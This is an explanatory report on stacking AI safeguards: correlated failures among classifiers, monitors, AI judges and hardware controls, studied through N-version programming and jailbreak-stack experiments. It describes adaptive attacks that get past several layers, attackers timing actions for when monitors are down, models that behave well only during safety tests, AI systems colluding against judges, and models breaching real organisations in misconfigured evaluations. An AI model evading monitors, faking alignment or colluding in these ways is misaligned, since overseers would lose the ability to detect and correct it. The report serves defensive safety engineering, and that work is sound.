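Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same population, so an input that was hard for one was hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the joint rate becomes:

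P = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance measures whether the same cases tend to be hard for both layers. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when cases that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other. Two different kinds of layer can therefore fail on the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose each layer still misses 82% of its hardest tenth of requests and 2% of the rest, but no request is hard for both. A tenth of requests are hard for the first layer only, another tenth are hard for the second only, and the remaining eight tenths are easy for both:

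0.1 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0036

The joint miss rate is about a third of the rate for independent layers and a nineteenth of the rate for layers with the same hard cases. Each layer's own miss rate is unchanged.

This benefit shrinks quickly if the layers' hard requests overlap. If half of each layer's hard requests are also hard for the other, the joint rate rises to about 0.036. The joint rate equals the independent figure when a tenth of the hard requests are shared, which is the overlap that chance alone would produce. Layers that use different technology therefore do better than independent layers only if they share fewer hard requests than that.

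This is the strongest theoretical case for combining hardware and software controls, but it applies only where either control could stop the danger on its own, as with the theft of model weights. A thief might evade a network monitor by sending the weights out in small pieces that look like normal traffic, but the pieces would still be encrypted. If the thief instead defeated the encryption through a flaw in the program that decrypts the weights, they would still have to get a very large file past the monitor.

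*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) distinguishes three ways of reducing coincident failures. With separation, designers isolate the layers from shared causes of failure, for example by using different power supplies or keeping development teams apart. At best, this normally makes the layers' failures independent. With forced diversity, designers build the layers by different methods without knowing exactly which weaknesses each method will produce. With tailored diversity, they use what they know about each layer's weaknesses to make the next layer strong where that one is weak. Ideally, nothing would then get past all the layers, though Littlewood and Strigini accept that this may be unattainable.

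The best pair of layers is not always the two with the lowest miss rates. Suppose 10% of requests are disguised, and a layer misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. If layers miss requests independently within each group, adding a second layer of the same kind gives a joint miss rate of 6.76%. Adding a different layer that misses 20% of requests in each group gives a joint miss rate of 2%, even though that layer alone misses twice as many requests as the first.

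Making layers different has drawbacks. In software, each version needs its own developers and testing, and an additional detector can bring more false alarms. Keeping teams apart can also hide mistakes in the instructions they share. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in several aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would restrict communication between software and systems engineers, which helps them find errors in the requirements. Both companies used different types of processor to protect against hardware faults.

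Testing can also make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may reduce the differences between programs. For example, if a company repairs two classifiers using the same list of known jailbreaks, both will improve on that list but may still miss the same jailbreaks outside it.

### When the attacker chooses the case

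The figures so far are averages over some mix of requests. An adaptive adversary, who studies the safeguards first, has no reason to send an average request. In the example with a hardest tenth, an attacker who has found the best type of request succeeds far more often:

| Safeguards | Average miss rate | Miss rate when the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Two layers with the same hard cases | 0.0676 | 0.67 |
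| Two layers with different hard cases | 0.0036 | 0.016 |

A second layer with the same weakness lowers this attacker's chance of success only from 0.82 to 0.67, while one with a different weakness lowers it about fiftyfold, to 0.016. The drop is larger because any request that is hard for one layer is easy for the other. Making the layers different is therefore even more valuable against an attacker than the average figures suggest.

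That protection depends on no request being hard for both layers to catch. If one request in a million is hard for both, the average miss rate stays at 0.0036 to four decimal places, but an attacker who finds such a request has a 67% chance of success. Finding one by random search would take about a million attempts. A skilled attacker might need far fewer, because each refusal can provide a clue.

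Tests on a fixed set of attacks can easily miss such a rare overlap. Yang measured agent safeguards without an adaptive attacker and warns that near-independence on such a set does not establish protection against someone looking for actions that every layer misses.

Persistence also helps the attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 43 attempts. This is a serious problem if the system lets people keep trying, but much less of one if the operator closes an account after a few suspicious requests.

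On the other hand, an attacker who can defeat each layer separately may still be unable to defeat both at once. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's example, fluent prose gets past a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text but does not help against a classifier that judges meaning. The attacker needs a single request that gets past both layers, and the two sets of successful requests may hardly overlap.

### Does probability apply to deliberate attacks?

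Littlewood and Strigini argue that a deliberate attack can have a meaningful probability, even though it is not a random event, because the defender cannot predict when it will happen. A software bug is also deterministic, but the defender does not know when the input that triggers it will arrive. Similarly, an attacker may follow a precise plan, but the system's owner does not know when the next successful attack will occur, and the attacker is uncertain about the system.

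They accept that intent matters in other ways. Attackers who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the rate of past intrusions can be a poor guide to the future. There is also plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds, but almost none for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore consider probability useful for comparing designs and for making an expert's assumptions visible so that others can challenge them, but they do not claim it can predict exactly how many attacks will succeed. This fairly modest use suits a safeguard stack well, because an engineer may be unable to estimate a layer's miss rate against a foreign intelligence service but can still conclude that two copies of the layer will share its design flaws.

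A more specific objection is that an attacker who can defeat one safeguard can just as easily defeat two copies of it. Littlewood and Strigini respond that this depends on the attack. They consider the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites and were designed so that any one of them could keep the service running:

- Physically attacking all 13 sites takes close to 13 times the effort of attacking one.
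- Guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each server also takes about 13 times the effort.
- A back door in software that all the servers use makes the additional effort minimal.
- If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the rest, having 13 gives the attacker more places to start.

Running copies of a system on several servers can protect against one attack and make another worse. Using different software on each server would help against a back door, but it would not stop one corrupted server from spreading false information to the others.

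### Can an attacker make unrelated failures coincide?

A stronger objection is that even if the layers have unrelated weaknesses, this doesn't matter against an intelligent opponent, who can make them fail together even when they would rarely do so by accident. If so, the defender would learn very little from measuring the correlation between their failures.

Two monitors that fail independently may still give little protection against an attacker who can disable them. Suppose each monitor stops working in 1% of hours, at unrelated times. Both are down in one hour out of 10,000, so an attacker who waits for that hour will need about 14 months on average. An attacker who can crash one monitor has to wait only for the other to fail, which takes about four days. An attacker who can crash both does not have to wait at all, even if the monitors' past failures show no correlation.

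This is a good reason not to treat a low correlation as a guarantee. Differences between layers are still valuable, because they determine what the attacker has to be able to do. An attacker can crash identical monitors with one method, but may need two methods if the monitors differ, and must use both without getting caught. For example, disguising a request does not extract a key from a chip, and an attacker who can do one may be unable to do the other.

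The defender can also counter the timing attack by stopping the system whenever either monitor is down, so that crashing one gives the attacker no unmonitored access. But this would halt the system about 2% of the time at the failure rates above, and it would let anyone able to crash a monitor shut down the service.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring how well each layer stops each category of attack, instead of relying on one average. Within a category, the share of attacks that both layers miss cannot exceed the share that the better layer misses. Averaging these limits, weighted by how common each category is, gives an upper limit on the miss rate of the whole stack without assuming that the layers fail independently.

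In the example where the layers have different hard cases, in every category at least one layer has a miss rate of 0.02. The stack's average miss rate therefore cannot exceed 0.02, even if an attacker concentrates on one category. If the layers have the same hard cases, the limit is 0.1 for the original mix of requests and rises to 0.82 if the attacker sends only disguised requests.

These limits apply to the average attack within a category, so a particular request may still get past both layers. Dividing the categories more finely, for example by type of disguise, makes such gaps easier to find. But the defender can only test known categories, and the attacker may invent a new one.

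## Do safeguards fail independently when tested?

A second layer's value depends on how often it misses the same cases as the first, which engineers can only learn by testing. Researchers tested ordinary programs for shared failures in the 1980s and have recently begun to test AI safeguards. Layers of the same kind have mostly failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The most encouraging result comes from pairing fixed rules with an AI judge, but it is based on very few joint failures.

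### Programs written by different people

N-version programming is a way of making software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. The usual argument for it assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

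Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar points against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, but Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

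Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while the statistics in the paper imply that this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so shared teaching at one of them does not explain these faults. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

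About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, which is the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggest that ordinary testing may be better at finding one person's unusual mistake than a misunderstanding many people share. If so, the faults left in well-tested layers are especially likely to be shared.

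The experiment covered a single problem, and the longest program had only about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique still objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements.

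### Replacing the students with AI agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It kept the original specification, the 200-case entry test and the million random cases. To make the programs as different as possible, the researchers used five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages. This gave 69 combinations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the entry test.

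Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The excess was much larger within a single language. The 13 Pascal programs, for instance, had 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

Changing the language or the coding tool often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs used different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was another geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, even though a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

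Ron and colleagues also tested whether majority voting helps despite these shared mistakes. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Single programs averaged 387 failures, while groups averaged 131, and 11,844 groups had no failures. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that N-version programming is useful with coding agents.

The improvement is real, but the averages overstate it. One program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the others failed only about 173 times on average. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that one program. In addition, 10,296 of the groups contained at least two programs that never failed, which guaranteed those groups a perfect record.

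Voting removed isolated errors very well but did almost nothing about a geometric mistake that some programs shared. The 5,452 groups that failed did so about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times, which suggests that nearly all of them contained two or more programs with that mistake.

### Seven safeguards around one model

People who attack an AI model look for weaknesses rather than trying inputs at random. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attacks that adapted to each one. They used two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and tried to make them produce 100 harmful behaviours.

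Two of the seven safeguards were filters that look for unnatural text, and two were probes that read the model's internal activity. The others were an AI classifier, an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a method that sends the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and uses the majority response.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "failing together" can mean three different things:

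1. **Same behaviour.** An attacker can obtain the same harmful behaviour despite either safeguard, perhaps with a different prompt for each.
2. **Same input.** Both safeguards miss the same prompt.
3. **Whole stack.** An attack succeeds against all the safeguards running together.

The formula for the joint miss rate requires the second quantity, but attacking each safeguard separately measures only the first. A company using the stack cares about the third, which neither of the others reliably predicts.

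### Why the correlations were inconclusive

On the first measure, the safeguards seemed to share many weaknesses. Correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs without the classifier. Pairs with the classifier had correlations close to zero, but mainly because it blocked almost everything, so there were few failures to compare.

As a baseline for these figures, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards and compared which behaviours each run obtained. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. This is the level of agreement to expect merely because an attack tends to succeed on the same behaviours each time.

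Two safeguards would need a correlation clearly above the baseline of 0.620 to show that they share a weakness specific to that pair. The highest correlation for any pair was only 0.026 above that. The experiment could not distinguish any pair from the baseline, because the three baseline comparisons ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and the estimates for individual pairs were even less certain.

A large part of the correlation reflected how easily the model produced each behaviour. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%.

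The safeguards' shared failures could not be attributed in this experiment to similarities between particular safeguards, but that does not mean the safeguards were independent, which would require a correlation near zero. The distinction matters to an engineer choosing which layers to combine, but less to a company that already relies on them, because behaviours that are easy to obtain can get past several layers whatever the reason.

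Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the second quantity by giving all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so the result isn't evidence that their blind spots overlap completely. Their thresholds were set to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, which was far too lenient to stop these attacks.

Two others blocked 7 and 30 of the prompts, while the classifier blocked 786. A high correlation can therefore mean that neither safeguard is doing anything. Comparing each safeguard with the unprotected model shows when this is the case.

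### Testing the whole stack

The classifier was so effective that it hid what the other layers contributed. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked a stack of the six other safeguards. The results for Vicuna show how much the estimate depends on the method:

| Method for estimating how often attacks get past all six safeguards | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply the success rates against each safeguard | About 14% |
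| Count the behaviours that got past every safeguard in separate tests | 47% |
| Attack the six safeguards together | 57% |

The first figure, a simple calculation from the published success rates, is too optimistic partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. The second avoids that mistake and does not assume independence, but the real stack still performed worse than that figure. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, which testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal.

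Six layers were slightly better than one. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards and 65% of the time against the best of the six. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

Attacks on the whole stack, including the classifier, succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3% against the classifier alone. These numbers are too small to show whether the other six layers helped. The classifier was weaker against a second kind of adaptive attack, which got past it 19% of the time.

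Interactions had an even greater effect on harmless requests. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of 100 harmless prompts, so the predicted refusal rate for the stack was 0.60. The actual rate was 0.83, because the stack refused all 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Without any safeguards, Vicuna refused eight.

Some of the safeguards change what the others evaluate, which could explain the extra refusals. The full stack refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless prompts. A company that tested its safeguards one at a time could therefore overestimate both its protection and its product's usefulness.

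Alotaibi and Ahmed found similar results for Llama 2 where they could measure them. Attacks got past the six-layer stack 6.3% of the time, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests. But the baseline correlations ranged too widely, from 0.171 to 0.504, for useful comparisons between pairs. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only about 15% of the time, which left too few successes to compare.

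The method works best on weak safeguards, because a safeguard that almost never fails provides almost no failures to correlate.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

Five of the seven safeguards in that experiment depended on the protected model in some way. Yang instead tested two layers with little in common. One is a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in text, and the other uses AI judges to interpret the text. Both determine whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as running a command that could delete a database.

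Yang collected 1,119 actions labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". The tests measured misses on the 560 that should have been blocked. There were four AI judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The difference between the two kinds of pair was large:

| Pair | Each layer's miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
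| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

The second judge stopped only about half of what the first one missed, while the rules stopped nearly 90%, even though they missed slightly more actions than the judge when tested alone. Across the panel, all six pairs of judges had a statistically significant correlation, but none of the four pairs of rules and a judge did.

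Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as those judges' misses overlapped with each other. This problem may grow, because Goel and colleagues, cited in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), found that different AI models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

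Yang's figures count an action as caught if a layer sends it to a person for review. The OpenAI judge often asked for review, so its miss rate was 1.4% under this definition but 9.8% if only a firm "block" counts. A company with nobody available to review these actions should use the higher figure.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses the value of a stack as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate if they all had the same typical miss rate:

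n = ln P / ln g

P is the joint miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which is √(p₁p₂) for two layers. Two independent layers score 2. Two layers that miss exactly the same cases score 1, because the second catches nothing the first misses.

For the two judges in the table, P is about 0.052 and g is 0.105, so n is about 1.3. By this measure, the second judge adds only about a third of a layer. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1. Across all the pairs tested, n ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 for two judges and from 1.80 to 2.13 for rules with a judge.

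The score measures only overlap, so two independent layers that each miss half of all dangerous actions also score 2, even though a quarter of those actions get past both. When two layers have different miss rates, their lowest possible score is above 1, so each score must be compared with the minimum for that pair.

A layer's own accuracy doesn't reliably show how much it adds to the stack either. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth when that layer was measured alone. But the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

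### Unfamiliar cases and doubts about independence

The default rules did not target cloud systems or software supply chains, the main subjects of one of Yang's three collections of actions. They missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in that collection, or 52.9%, compared with about 6% in the other two.

Those two collections had given the rules an advantage because the developers had tuned the rules on one and added new rules when the other exposed gaps. Yang also developed the system that uses these rules, so an independent test would be valuable.

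Even if the failures are independent, a rule layer that misses 52.9% of dangerous actions lets through about half of those the other layer misses. Ghanem argues that fixed checks and mathematical proofs can restore independence between AI systems, but only for the types of fault they cover. Yang's results fit this argument well, since the rules were a useful second layer only where someone had written suitable patterns.

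Yang does not claim to have established independence, partly because the rules and the judge in the table both missed only seven actions, which leaves considerable uncertainty. Yang's confidence interval corresponds to a joint miss rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice what independence predicts.

Before collecting the final judges' verdicts, Yang also set a standard for treating the layers as practically independent. It used the odds ratio, which divides the odds that one layer misses an action the other missed by the odds that it misses an action the other caught. A ratio of 1 means no association, and Yang required good evidence that the true ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four rules-and-judge pairs met this standard. Three had too few failures to meet it even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1.

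All four pairs passed a looser test, which required a correlation below 0.30. This is weak evidence that their failures were independent, because a pair of AI judges whose failures were clearly related also passed.

The contrast was also weaker on 558 risky scripts collected by another research team. Every layer missed most of them. Pairs that combined rules with a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though they still overlapped less than pairs of judges. Combining different technologies provides less protection when nearly every case is hard for every layer.

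Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, so the low joint miss rate does not show how hard it would be to get past both layers deliberately.

### Filtering training data and circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues tested two layers inside the model together, their training-data filter and circuit breaking, which is a form of extra training applied to a finished model. Circuit breaking is meant to disrupt the model's processing of dangerous subjects. It changes the model's internal activity on harmful text so that it no longer resembles the original, while keeping its activity on harmless text the same.

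O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking complemented filtering against attacks that put dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering does not stop a model from using that information, but circuit breaking can interfere with that use.

The benefit is probably much smaller when an attacker only fine-tunes the model. Filtering resists fine-tuning much better than circuit breaking does, so it would likely provide most of the protection.

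Fine-tuning the model and then supplying the missing documents still defeated the combination of filtering and circuit breaking. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the documents then replaced what the filter had removed. The attacker therefore did not need one method that worked on both layers. Tests that use one type of attack at a time would show a clear benefit from combining the layers but miss this weakness.

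### What the tests suggest about hardware

None of these experiments included a hardware layer. Yang's finding is the most relevant because it suggests that layers with very different mechanisms may miss different cases. Hardware and software controls differ from each other even more than fixed rules and AI judges do, since rules and judges both read the text of an action.

Yang compared only two types of mechanism, text patterns and chat models, and warns that this is too few to reveal a trend. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a bigger difference in technology always means less overlap.

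Theft of model weights would be a good test case because both kinds of control could stop it. Researchers could try the same attacks against a network barrier, against weights that only an attested program can decrypt, and against both together. They could do some of this with existing technology, but someone would have to build the proposed guarantee processors before they could be tested.

Physical attacks would be much harder to study in large numbers. Yang could test hundreds of actions because sending text to an AI judge takes few resources, but breaking into an accelerator is slow and may destroy it. Strong hardware also creates the problem that Alotaibi and Ahmed found with strong safeguards. If nobody can break an enclosure, researchers cannot measure whether its failures coincide with those of the software.

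Very low joint failure rates are hard to demonstrate. If a test of n independent random cases produces no joint failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

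Duplicate hardware can be much more reliable when parts wear out independently, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains, but duplication does not help against a shared design flaw. Knight and Leveson give the example of an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They add that hardware designers supplement redundancy and separate designs by looking for ways several parts could fail together, then changing the design to remove them or make them less likely. For a combined safeguard stack, this is more practical than trying to prove independence through testing, because engineers can begin before the hardware exists.

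## What could make the hardware and software layers fail together?

In a combined system, a classifier and a guarantee processor would depend on the same signing keys, updates, suppliers, rules and authorities, so they could fail together even though they have little in common as machines. The beta factor measures shared causes like these. In the beta-factor model, they produce most joint failures once each layer is reliable on its own. Nobody can yet measure the beta factor for a full stack of hardware and software controls, because nobody has built one. But the published designs already contain several points where one event could disable both layers.

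### Stolen and misused keys

A chip's root of trust accepts any firmware with a valid signature, so someone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can sign firmware that ignores expired licences. If that firmware also handles attestation, it can report the fingerprint of an approved program while running a different one. The limit on the chip and the check on the classifier would then both fail, even though every signature would still look correct.

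Carmakers face the same problem. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes how a carmaker's root key typically authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. An attacker who obtains the private keys could spread malicious firmware with valid signatures through a whole fleet. Manufacturers commonly keep these keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without releasing the key.

A thief could also steal a licensing authority's key and use it to issue unlimited licences for Petrie's off-switches. Petrie suggests storing the keys in hardware security modules, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches of 100,000 chips, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 chips instead of a million, provided the authority stored the ten keys separately.

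Recovering from a theft of the keys would be difficult. Petrie's design fixes the matching public key in the circuits so that nobody can later install the wrong one, but this also stops the authority from replacing it on finished chips. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, but each backup is another place where the keys could be stolen.

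Key holders can also misuse their own keys. The signed update process lets governments replace old rules with new ones, and Aarne and Petrie add an option to extend the old rules if the governments cannot agree. A government could publicly sign a stricter rule, then secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres. Chips running on the extension would not detect the newer rule.

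Aarne and Petrie propose three defences. Extensions could require signatures from a larger share of the governments, although a few governments could then block an extension more easily. Chips could attest which version they are running, but a government might claim to have lost the chips it was hiding. Each government could also keep its key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, though nobody has worked out the details of such a device.

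### A faulty update

A faulty update can defeat both layers without an attacker. Suppose a bug in the update makes every guarantee processor treat all licences as valid and all programs as approved. Signature checks would not block the update, because the authorised parties signed it. Rollback protection would make the problem worse, since operators could not return to the previous version and would have to wait for a corrected one.

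A bug that rejects valid licences would stop the chips instead. This is safer in one respect, but AI systems that monitor other models also run on accelerators. If the monitors ran on licensed chips and the model ran on older ones, the bug could stop the monitors while the model kept running.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that early firmware versions should expire after about a month, so that corrections reach every chip quickly. Later versions could last longer as the firmware became more stable. However, a faulty update would reach the chips just as quickly.

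Sending each update to a small share of chips first would limit the damage from a bug, but different owners would temporarily follow different rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could deliberately delay a stricter update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rule. A staged release would therefore work better for fixing bugs than for introducing new limits between rivals.

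### Flaws in shared parts

In a combined system, a trusted execution environment might both protect the model weights and prove, through attestation, that a classifier is running. A single flaw could then expose the weights and make the proof worthless. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes find serious vulnerabilities in these environments that can be exploited without physical intrusion. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that physical attacks can undermine attestation on commercial processors.

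Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Even a well-equipped laboratory would struggle to alter thousands of finished chips one at a time, but a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging can appear in an entire production run. Ansari also calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure because so much of the flexHEG design depends on it.

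Random inspections of finished chips could reveal a backdoor. If 1% of the chips contained it, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. This works only if the inspectors can recognise the alteration.

Inspectors who compare a chip with its approved design will also miss a weakness in the design itself. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, that people have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening. They suggest that rival states design the security hardware together and justify every choice to one another.

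States that cannot cooperate this closely could each build their own security processor and put both in every device. The device would stop if the two processors disagreed, so a backdoor in one could not secretly approve forbidden work. But either side could disable the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A majority vote among three processors would prevent this, although two saboteurs working together could take control.

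The layers could also fail together if they rely on the same cryptography. If someone learned to forge one type of signature, perhaps with a future quantum computer, every check that used it could fail. Petrie's security blocks without cryptography would still work. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits and reveal 50 of them in each monthly licence. After five years and about 100 licences, up to half the bits would be public. An attacker would then need roughly 34 million guesses to forge a licence, which would take about a year at one guess per second. However, the authority has to store a copy of every secret, and someone could steal those copies.

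### Approved software can enforce a bad rule

Attestation verifies which software is running, but not whether it works correctly. If all the parties have approved a classifier with a blind spot, a matching fingerprint only confirms that the flawed classifier is running.

Both layers can fail together if they depend on the same rule. Suppose regulators require a strict classifier only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer trains a smaller model, then lets it use much more computation for each answer, which can improve its abilities without further training. Ansari lists this among the known loopholes in training thresholds. The chip would correctly report a total below the limit, and the serving software would correctly leave the strict classifier off. A dangerous model could then run without adequate safeguards even though both layers worked as designed.

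A better threshold would close this gap but probably leave others, because regulators would be writing rules for technology that its own developers do not fully understand. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest banning a few especially dangerous kinds of training on the chip, and expecting developers to share verified safety tests for other powerful models.

Correcting a bad rule could take a long time. If every government has to approve a change, the one most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rule can be. Requiring approval from more governments protects against abuse but makes a weak rule harder to strengthen.

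One partial remedy is to base the two layers on different evidence. The chip could limit computation, while tests of the model's abilities determine which classifier it needs. An outdated computation threshold would then weaken the hardware limit without also switching off the classifier.

### One setup error, several protections

A configuration error can do as much damage as a wrong rule. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured evaluations that year.

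A test of hacking ability is especially vulnerable to setup errors because it makes several safeguards less useful. The tester wants the model to attack, so refusals would spoil the test. A monitor that looks for attacks would raise an alarm even when the test was going to plan. This leaves the network boundary to keep the attack away from real targets, and OpenAI's incidents of July and September 2026 are further evidence that such boundaries can fail.

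The proposed hardware controls would probably not have prevented a mistake of this kind. Attestation would confirm that approved software was running on authorised chips, and a hacking test can fit within almost any practical limit on computation. A chip also cannot detect that an address meant for a simulated company belongs to a real one.

A single setup error can also affect several companies that share no hardware or software. If they hire the same contractor to prepare their tests, one mistake in the contractor's template could remove the boundary at all of them. Each company can reduce this risk by checking the boundary itself, for example by trying to reach an outside address before the model starts.

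### Shared weaknesses in alignment training

The safeguards inside a model may also have common weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. They asked whether each technique was vulnerable to seven general conditions under which it might fail. Their summary table gives these totals:

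| Technique | How it works | Weaknesses, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
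| Representation engineering | Developers change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three cheapest and easiest techniques to use with current models, but they have almost the same weaknesses, so combining them may add little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses in the table, but companies may be unwilling to accept their cost or lower performance.

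Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, a pretense that representation engineering could miss. Representation engineering is less vulnerable than debate to two AIs working together to deceive the judge. Dung and Mai think the two methods together could cover almost all seven weaknesses, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

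Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it is best read as a list of combinations to test. A mark in their table means that a condition could defeat a technique, but the table does not show how likely this is, so the totals cannot be converted into a failure correlation. The table is also inconsistent with the text in places. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as safe from both. Counting these two would give it four weaknesses instead of two.

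### Which weaknesses would reach the hardware?

Dung and Mai considered only ways of training or designing the AI itself, and left out hardware controls. The last column below is therefore an inference from the hardware proposals, not one of their findings:

| Condition | Techniques affected in Dung and Mai's table | Likely effect on hardware controls |
|---|---|---|
| People will not pay for safety | 2, and 1 unclear | Strong: they may refuse to buy or maintain the hardware |
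| AI abilities grow extremely fast or suddenly | 4, and 1 unclear | Strong: computing limits become outdated, and AI may find flaws in firmware |
| A model pretends to share its developers' aims | 4 | Only if a chip's decision depends on the model's behaviour in a test |
| AI systems collude | 3, and 1 unclear | Only if an AI helps decide what the chip allows |
| Training on a narrow task causes wider misbehaviour | 4 | Little: a computing limit still applies but does not detect the misbehaviour |
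| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | 4 | Little for counting operations; strong for judging safety |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | 6 | Little for fixed limits; strong if the chip relies on safety tests |

A simple counter avoids most of these weaknesses because it does not need to understand the model. More ambitious hardware would be less independent of the model. Davidad, for example, suggests keeping a model's weights encrypted until the model passes safety tests. A model that behaved well only during testing could pass, and the hardware would then release the weights as designed. Davidad also suggests having the chip run a second AI that looks for ways to attack the first, but the two AIs might collude.

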